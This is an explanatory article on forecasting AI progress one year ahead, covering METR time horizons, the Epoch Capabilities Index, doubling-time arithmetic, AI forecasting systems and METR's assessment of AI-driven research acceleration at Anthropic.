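# Forecasting AI progress one year ahead: why it has become both easier and harder, and how to score the forecasts

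## What is a one-year AI forecast, and how much change does a year now hold?

A one-year AI forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do about twelve months from now, or about some quantity that depends on them, such as a test score or a company's revenue. Researchers, company leaders, survey panels and independent writers all make such forecasts. A year is short enough that people still remember a forecast when it can be checked. Until recently, AI didn't change much in that time, but on several measures it now progresses about as much in one year as it used to in two.

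The basic unit is the forecasting question, which names an outcome, a date and the evidence that will settle the answer. The question's resolution is the decision on what the answer turned out to be, made under rules the question's writer set in advance.

When the question is whether an event will happen, the forecast is a probability. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of developers building an AI in 2027 that can fully automate AI research was under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Scoring that forecast would require a single number from him.

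Forecasters usually answer a question about a quantity with a median and percentiles on either side. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the length of the software tasks that the best AI model would complete about half the time at the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median was 24 hours of human work, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. She thought the outcome equally likely to fall above or below her median; for a group, the median forecast is the middle one when its members' forecasts are ranked. Her percentiles imply a 60% probability that the outcome will fall between 15 and 40 hours. Many surveys ask instead for an 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Percentiles and probabilities can be converted into each other, since an 80th percentile of 40 hours means a 20% probability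 that the figure will exceed 40 hours. As of early December 2026, the forecast is still open, although Cotra wrote in March that it felt much too conservative.

### The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Cotra's quantity is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit group in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as a way to express AI capability in units of human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model inside a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and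 manages its steps, and runs each task six times. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results, with the model's chance of success falling as the logarithm of human time rises. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls with length, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%, which works out at h divided by 4^(1/b), so it is always the shorter of the two.

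The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people; the model usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success also varies across two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the task, like a new hire, and the tasks have clear success criteria that a program can check. A horizon of eight hours therefore does not mean that a model can do a professional's full day of work.

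*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series in round numbers: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last value has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure above 16 hours with the tasks it had at the time.

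The second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems on which developers compare models, into a single score per model. An individual benchmark separates models only while their scores lie somewhere in the middle. Very weak models all score near zero, and very strong ones all score near 100%, at which point the benchmark is saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, proposed the statistical method behind the index. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and uses the gap between the two to explain the model's score. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then still be compared, provided that enough other models link their benchmarks together.

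An ECI point, unlike an hour of work, has no everyday meaning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The ECI has climbed at a roughly steady rate, which would therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

### From doubling times to growth in a year

Forecasters usually state the speed of such growth as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every d days, it grows in one year by a factor of

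2^(365/d)

and the exponent, 365/d, is the number of doublings that fit into the year.

Most of the doubling times people cite come from Time Horizon 1.1, a January 2026 release in which METR (2026) re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks and fitted the trend over three periods. The doubling time was about 196 days for frontier models since 2019 (which METR rounds to seven months), 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. Some months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the group's own estimates of the current doubling time. The group, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, had previously used a median of 5.5 months. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved to 4 months and his colleague Eli Lifland to 4.5.

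| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year | Years needed at the 196-day rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6× | 1.0 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | 4.5 months | 2.7 | 6.3× | 1.4 |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9× | 1.5 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 4 months | 3.0 | 8× | 1.6 |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17× | 2.2 |

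As the last column shows, a year of growth with an 89-day doubling time contains as many doublings as 2.2 years at the long-run rate. Using a long-run doubling time of 207 days instead of 196 would change this little, with long-run growth of 3.4× a year and a ratio of 2.3.

Cotra's uncertainty about the end of the year was, in effect, uncertainty about which of the growth rates in the table would hold. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, so her three percentiles imply growth of about 3×, 5× and 8× over the year. The lowest is a little slower than the trend since 2019, and the highest is exactly a doubling every four months. Growth at the 89-day rate would have led to a horizon of about 85 hours, twice her 80th percentile.

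At the end of 2026, the most commonly used of these rates is a doubling time of about four months. The 89-day figure dates from January, before METR corrected a curve-fitting error in March and before it had tested Opus 4.6. METR has since extended its tasks again, in a 20 November update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The same account gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but that is the recent rate. The original paper gave seven months and added that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

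### Is a doubling always the same amount of progress?

The comparison in the table assumes that equal proportional gains in time horizon are equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It let a task's difficulty for AI vary freely with the time the task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight-line relation. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear in the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

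GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025. The trends in the fast rows, since 2023 and since 2024, both cross the easy stretch, so some of their extra speed may come from the scale and not from the models. The rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 is entirely above that stretch and just as steep, from 3 hours to 12 in six months, or two doublings. But the measurement behind it is very uncertain. If the true value for Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of METR's interval, the horizon would not have doubled once.

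Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well several curves fit four metrics and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. The ECI is not based on human working time, so Fithian's objection does not apply to the ECI result.

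The newest estimate covers only Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR investigated the company for eleven weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The assessment draws on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models. According to the findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In METR's words, Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year".

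This is close to the 2.2 in the table partly by coincidence. METR's headline comparison for Anthropic uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, when time horizons were already growing at their faster rate, while the table's baseline is the whole period since 2019. If both estimates are right, Anthropic's latest year was fast even compared with the recent period of faster growth.

The figure is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts the result but concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump in spring 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration was catching up with the frontier, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending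 and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason, and credits most of the present acceleration to AI itself. The dispute over causes matters mainly for forecasting whether next year will bring as much change as last year did.

Evidence from work inside the companies is less clear than the benchmark results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had done in March on tasks half as long, which implies that the length of task they can handle doubled at least once in seven months. That fits both the old rate of progress and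 the new one. The gain is smaller at a stricter standard of 80% success. Naam calculates that agents meet it only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Naam also calculates that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. The claim that a year now brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate is best supported for well-specified tasks whose results a program can check.

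### Two meanings of "compressed timelines"

People who say that AI timelines have become compressed may mean that a trend covers more ground in a year than it used to, which is what the table measures, or that milestones which once seemed distant have come close. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the second kind of compression among people who worry about AI takeover. They used to place their most extreme fears perhaps a decade away and now place them in the next few years, with Kokotajlo expecting an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. The article also notes that this circle is small and that most of its members still think in terms of a few years rather than months.

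The first meaning concerns measurements and the second concerns beliefs, and one can change without the other. The AI Futures Project's update includes both kinds of change. Its milestone, the automated coder, is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of the shorter doubling time. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks such a system needs from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, a requirement one third as long is met about six months sooner, even if no trend speeds up.

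The second kind of compression turns long-range questions into short-range ones. Whether AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2027 was a long-range question when people first asked it. In December 2026 it is a one-year forecast, with the same deadline as a question about next year's benchmark scores. Some questions involve both kinds of compression. For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, people selected for their record in forecasting tournaments, to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. They then estimated the probability that AI progress would more than triple in speed, so that each year brought as much progress as the past three. METR's estimate for Anthropic, 1.9, is well below three.

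People disagree about whether this makes one-year forecasts easier or harder. Some argue that they are easier because measured trends are now strong enough to support a twelve-month forecast, and forecasters see the results soon enough to learn from them. Others argue that they are harder because progress is now so fast that a small error in the estimated rate produces a large error in the forecast, and because models may become too capable for the existing tests to measure before the year is over.

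## What makes AI progress easier to forecast a year ahead than it was?

In 2023, forecasting the best AI model of the following year largely meant guessing how good one or two releases would be. Forecasters now have many more releases to base their forecasts on, a scale on which progress has been fairly steady, and software that can make the forecasts for them. How much each of these helps depends on the question, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

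### More releases in a year

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, and nobody outside a few companies knew when a better model would come or how much better it would be. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, which relays an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest after GPT-4's was held by OpenAI's o1 and lasted a little over three months.

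At that pace, a year's progress is the sum of about seven steps, and surprisingly large steps partly cancel out surprisingly small ones. If the steps were independent and equally variable, the uncertainty of their total, relative to its size, would shrink with the square root of the number of steps. The relative uncertainty for seven steps would then be a little over a third of that for a single step.

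The date of any single release also matters less. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, each new record by a reasoning model raised the top score by about two points on average. A release delayed from December to January therefore lowers the year-end top score by about two months' worth of progress. When a single model could lead for a year, the same delay could determine whether the forecast was right.

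The steps are not really independent, though. A few companies make nearly all of them, copy each other's methods and compete for the same chips, so a new technique or a shared obstacle soon affects them all. Developers may also be dividing the same amount of progress into smaller releases. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, described Google's Gemini 4 Neon, from 18 November, as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon and as part of an accelerating release schedule. Smaller, more frequent releases make dates less uncertain but do little to help forecasters predict the whole year's progress.

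### Extending the ECI line

Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the ECI shows how simple an extrapolation can be. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she started from the best score at the time, 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and noted that the top score had recently grown by 15.5 points a year. Adding one year's growth gives 169.5, and her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169.

Epoch AI has since published a more careful version of the same calculation. It fitted a straight line through the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had the highest score when they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. To get a 90% prediction interval, Epoch refitted the line on 500 resampled versions of the scores to account for uncertainty in the slope, and added the usual scatter of individual models around the line. The forecast for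 the end of December 2026 is 169.9, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.3. That range is equivalent to eight or nine months of progress.

| Date in 2026 | Best model | Its ECI score | Epoch's line | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 158.9–166.9 |
| 27 August | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 165.0 | 161.7–170.5 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 165.3 | 162.0–170.8 |
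| November (line at 12 November) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 173.4 | 168.0 | 164.5–174.1 |
| 31 December | still open | | 169.9 | 166.2–176.3 |

No model in Epoch's data beat Fable 5 between June and the end of August, which on its own could have looked like a slowdown. By the end of August the top score was 2.5 points below the line, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put it back above the line in a day. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the newest top score, 173.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. Fable 5.2's score is only just inside the interval, and the line would not reach it until about the end of March 2027.

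Cotra's question stays open until 31 December, but the best score is already more than four points above her median. It could fall only if Epoch AI revised its estimates. Small revisions are normal because Epoch repeats its fit as new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro's score, for instance, has dropped from 154.0 to 153.1 since the model's release.

The simple trend is off by four points, while a forecast of no change would now be off by 19, so using the trend removes more than three quarters of the error. The remaining four points may be ordinary scatter or an early sign that the trend is bending upwards.

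Extending a trend line fails when the trend breaks, as it did in 2024. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In its newer analysis, the separate line for models without reasoning rises by only 6 points a year. That line stood at about 132.5 in September 2024, so a forecaster who extended it by a year would have predicted about 139 for September 2025. GPT-5 had already scored 150 by then, so the forecast would have been too low by 11 points, almost twice the growth it predicted.

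The time horizon also sped up that same year, by 40% in October 2024 according to Epoch AI, so switching measures would not have avoided the problem. The ECI has had one clear break in about three and a half years of good data. That rate would suggest about a one in four chance of another break next year, but one break is too few to estimate the rate well.

Steady growth in the index also does not mean steady growth in everything people want to forecast, and a model can gain several points without improving at what is being forecast. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test of learning from experience based on a complex board game, and reported that AI still struggled with it. Revenue is even more uncertain. Cotra gave 20th and 80th percentiles of $60 billion and $300 billion, a fivefold range, for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic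 and xAI in December 2026.

### Forecasting a single benchmark with log-odds

Most forecasting questions ask about a particular benchmark and not about the ECI. A straight line through percentages works badly there, because it eventually passes 100%. Forecasters can avoid this by converting the score p into log-odds,

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 at a score of 50% and grows without limit as the score approaches 100%. They extend the trend in L and convert the result back into a percentage.

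This works for the same reason that the ECI does. Epoch assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability on the ECI scale, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. Solving for the log-odds gives L = a(C − D), so if C rises by 14 points a year, L rises by 14a. A benchmark with a = 1/7 would gain 2 log-odds a year, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e², or about 7.4.

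| Score today | Log-odds today | Log-odds in a year | Score in a year | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.9 | −1.9 | 13% | 11 |
| 20% | −1.4 | 0.6 | 65% | 45 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.0 | 88% | 38 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 4.2 | 98.5% | 8.5 |

The same underlying progress can thus look like a leap or like stagnation, depending on where the benchmark starts. A high starting score also makes the forecast easy but uninformative. If the true gain were anywhere between 1 and 3 log-odds, a benchmark that starts at 90% would end between 96% and 99.4%, while one that starts at 20% would end between 40% and 83%.

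Cotra used the link between index and benchmark to convert her ECI forecast into a score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. An ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on its first three tiers, but she guessed that the real score would be nearer 80% because progress would probably slow as the benchmark approached saturation. The logistic curve already includes some slowing near the top, but her further correction may well be justified. For instance, if a benchmark's answer key contains mistakes, even a perfect model cannot reach 100%, and the log-odds of its score stop rising.

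The method is weakest when scores are near 0%. In December 2024, Cotra forecast FrontierMath scores when the best was about 2%. Roughly a week later, OpenAI announced 24% for its model o3, a gain of about 2.7 log-odds, or more than a year's worth at the rate in the table. A score of 2% rests on a handful of solved problems, so forecasters can hardly tell how close the models are to solving many more. At 0%, the log-odds aren't defined. New benchmarks are usually made too hard for current models, so the ones people most want to forecast often start near 0%.

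### What is already in place for next year

Trends in scores depend partly on inputs, and some of next year's inputs are already in place. A large data centre usually takes more than a year to plan and build, so most of the computing power that AI companies will have next December is running or under construction today. Many of the models they will release in the first months of the year are already being trained or tested. Companies have also committed most of the money that matters for a one-year forecast, whereas a five-year forecast requires guessing whether investors will keep paying. Short forecasts have always had this advantage, but it probably matters more now that training depends on such large data centres.

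According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment of Anthropic, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. Globaia also reports that METR measured faster growth than Anthropic did, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Some of the progress the public will see next year therefore existed inside the company by October 2026.

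Few forecasters can see these inputs directly, so most must infer them from construction sites and company announcements. METR could examine Anthropic's unreleased models, but even it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during its investigation and may have missed some. It also saw a significant risk of even faster acceleration. The inputs are therefore better evidence that progress will continue than that it will continue at the present rate.

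The models now in training also help forecast only part of the year. If the lead keeps changing every seven weeks, the next few leaders may come from these models, but developers will build later ones with methods they haven't chosen yet. A finished model may also not reach the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI made its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, available only to approved customers. Such a decision can matter as much as training when the question is about publicly available models.

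### Learning from last year's forecasts

A one-year forecast can be scored while its author still remembers the reasoning behind it. In December 2024, Cotra recorded forecasts for the end of 2025. A year later she compared them with the results and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She published her forecasts for 2026 in January 2026. Forecasters can also notice an error well before the deadline, as Cotra did in March when she judged her time-horizon forecast too conservative.

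But one round of feedback can mislead. The results of Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 suggested that she had been too optimistic. If she had then lowered the growth rate in her ECI forecast for 2026, that forecast would be further from the current score than it is.

A forecaster who answers twenty questions in the same year doesn't get twenty independent lessons. As Scott Alexander points out on his blog Astral Codex Ten, AI capabilities are correlated, so one could treat the many underestimates between 2022 and 2026 as a single large error. A surprisingly good year for AI makes all the cautious forecasts look bad, and the next year can then favor forecasts that err in the opposite direction.

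### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters can now also get help from AI. Alexander writes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. The most successful AI systems in an autumn 2025 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus spent about $1.40 per question. At that price, someone could get new forecasts on hundreds of questions about AI every week.

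The best forecasting systems are usually ordinary language models inside a specialised harness. The harness from the start-up Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters the results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. In the autumn tournament, the five best systems scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same models without a harness, about as much as the models themselves improve in nine months.

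The main evidence that such systems have caught up with the best humans comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Half of a system's overall score comes from questions that software generates from data series such as share prices, and the other half from questions on public forecasting platforms. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems no longer differed significantly from that of superforecasters. The p-value for a test of equal accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions, which no named system had done before.

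These p-values mean the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference in either direction. FRI acknowledges a second weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then, so FRI compares the two using a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters and so has an interest in the result, had raised several objections that spring. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that in March four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which uses only the data-series questions. By April, three of the four had fallen back below them. On the platform questions, the best AI system at the time had a Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated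 probability and the outcome) about 50% higher than the superforecasters'. The July result is stronger evidence than the March one because it includes both types of question, but the April reversal shows that a small lead can disappear quickly.

Metaculus has compared people and AI more directly, by having professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions at the same time. The professionals' team beat the team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Three of the four margins were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the widest was in the last contest. In May 2026, professionals were still ahead of every individual bot on the platform's running leaderboard.

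The two records partly measure different things. Metaculus's writers compose questions by hand, including numerical and multiple-choice ones, while ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. The running leaderboard also tests models with a fairly simple harness, not specialised systems like Cassi's, and the last of the quarterly contests took place a year before FRI's announcement. Metaculus's comparison is therefore fairer but older. Alexander goes further than either and writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans both on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. He expects general models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are about six months behind the specialised systems, to catch up by the end of 2026. That would be a rapid change from the spring 2026 Cup, where one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 33rd out of 1,130, but also only 33rd among the 54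 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### Do these results apply to one-year questions about AI?

None of these results shows that AI systems are good at forecasting AI a year ahead. ForecastBench includes questions with deadlines from a week to ten years away, but as Good Judgment points out, most of those resolved so far had short deadlines. A system that entered in spring 2026 cannot have any resolved one-year forecasts by July. FRI planned to add questions that ask for percentiles, along with a new round of superforecaster predictions, in autumn 2026.

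Some of the skill on the leaderboard may also come from copying market forecasts. When researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the current market forecast along with the question, its answers correlated with the market's at 0.994, and it returned the same number for 26 of 122 questions. Copying a well-informed market is a sensible way to score well, but it won't help with questions about AI that no market covers.

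The usual forecasting methods may also work badly for AI. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would within the year solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. He counts this forecast as a failure. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust a little. In AI, he suggests, it may work better to start from a general theory such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Other experts he spoke to see no special problem, since events that a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should sometimes happen.

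FRI's researchers told Alexander that instructing an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix its forecasts, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply for each.

ForecastBench provides one small test, because when AI will match superforecasters is a question about AI progress. In October 2025, a straight line through earlier results pointed to parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. FRI's panel survey, published in February 2026, asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. FRI judged parity likely in July 2026, four months before the extrapolated date. Because the survey asked about beating superforecasters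 rather than matching them, its medians could still prove right, but only if the small step from parity to a higher score takes AI another year and a half or more.

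## What makes AI progress harder to forecast a year ahead than it was?

The faster a quantity grows, the more an error in its estimated growth rate matters. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of a doubling time could be wrong by 20% in either direction. At its long-run rate, the time horizon doubles every 207 days and grows 3.4-fold in a year, but the 20% error gives a range of 2.8-fold to 4.6-fold. At the rate for models since 2024, it doubles every 89 days, and the same error gives a range of 10.7-fold to 35-fold.

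A year contains N = 365/d doublings, and growth over the year is 2^N. If d could be wrong by a fraction e either way, the high end of the range exceeds the low end by a factor of

2^(2eN / (1 − e²))

With e at 20%, each extra doubling in the year stretches the range by about a third.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Range if the doubling time is 20% off | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|
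| 207 days | 3.4× | 2.8× to 4.6× | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 8× | 5.7× to 13× | 2.4 |
| 89 days | 17× | 10.7× to 35× | 3.3 |

Some of this extra difficulty comes from the unit used to measure progress. On the ECI, steady progress adds points instead of multiplying hours. A 20% error either way on Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year gives a yearly gain of 11 to 17 points, and doubling the pace would only double the width of that range.

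Forecasts of the time horizon also start from an uncertain value. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. That is 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of growth at one doubling every four months. All of this uncertainty remains in a forecast of what models will really be able to do next year. Forecasting METR's next published estimate is different because the current estimate is a known number, but the new one will have its own measurement error.

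### A forecast between two trends

A forecaster may also be unsure which trend will hold. From a horizon of five hours, the slow trend leads to about 17 hours after a year and the fast one to about 86. A forecaster who splits the difference, counting in doublings, would predict 38 hours.

But neither trend leads to 38 hours. Even with a 20% error in the doubling time, the slow trend ends between 14 and 23 hours and the fast one between 53 and 175. A forecaster who believes one of the two trends will hold, but forecasts 38 hours with a narrow interval, has put most of the probability on outcomes they don't expect.

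The alternative is a weighted mixture. The forecaster gives the slow trend a probability w and works out, for any number of hours x, the probability that the outcome will be below x:

F(x) = w · F_slow(x) + (1 − w) · F_fast(x)

F_slow and F_fast are the same probabilities for a forecaster who knew that the slow trend or the fast trend, respectively, would hold. The median is the x at which F reaches 50%. The table assumes that the number of doublings follows a normal distribution around each trend, with an 80% interval extending 20% above and below it.

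| Weight on the slow trend | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Probability of more than 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14 hours | 20 hours | 116 hours | 38% |
| 50% | 14 hours | 28 hours | 125 hours | 48% |
| 40% | 15 hours | 56 hours | 132 hours | 57% |

When a forecaster lowers the weight on the slow trend from 60% to 40%, a modest change of opinion, the median nearly triples but the 10th and 90th percentiles hardly move. Two people with similar views can therefore publish very different medians, and a reader who sees only the medians will overestimate their disagreement. The weights, or the probabilities of passing several thresholds, describe such a forecast much better than the median does.

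There are good reasons to forecast about 38 hours, but they require a different belief. A forecaster might believe that the doubling time is about four months, which would give 40 hours. A forecaster who finds the evidence for that rate convincing can add it to the mixture as a third trend with its own weight. Another might expect the fast trend to give way to the slow one partway through the year. Six months at each rate gives exactly the halfway value.

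*METR Time Horizons*, an essay prompted by METR's January 2026 update, estimates that the time horizon is growing about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By then, it argues, reinforcement learning, in which models train by trial and reward, will take up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. Companies could expand this training very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but they can't keep doing so indefinitely.

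### When AI speeds up AI research

Both trends in the mixture assume that the growth rate doesn't depend on how good the models already are. But if AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and the growth rate would rise. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for this pattern by testing several candidate trends, including a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper as it rises, on data held back from the fit. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models did best, but the test came too early to include most of this year's models.

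The best evidence on this question now comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it could use, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, the amount of code written, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

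METR's main conclusion is a judgement by its staff, not a calculation. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most people who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team. The judgement draws partly on the faster growth of Anthropic's internal capability index, and the statistical interval around that growth covers only part of the uncertainty.

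METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and does not yet do much of the work on its own.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted so much. METR says the company's stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agrees with many of the conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

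METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it free access to models. The redactions are a bigger problem for forecasters than METR's independence, because the public has a range of 1.3 to 3 and very little information to narrow it.

### Not knowing the current pace

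Published estimates of how much AI has sped up Anthropic have risen quickly. In August, the company's public risk report described a significant speed-up that fell short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 then gave 1.7, and METR's figure was 1.9 with unreleased models included.

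METR thinks the public August report understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A forecaster who relied on public figures in August would have started from too slow a pace, and that error would affect the whole year's forecast.

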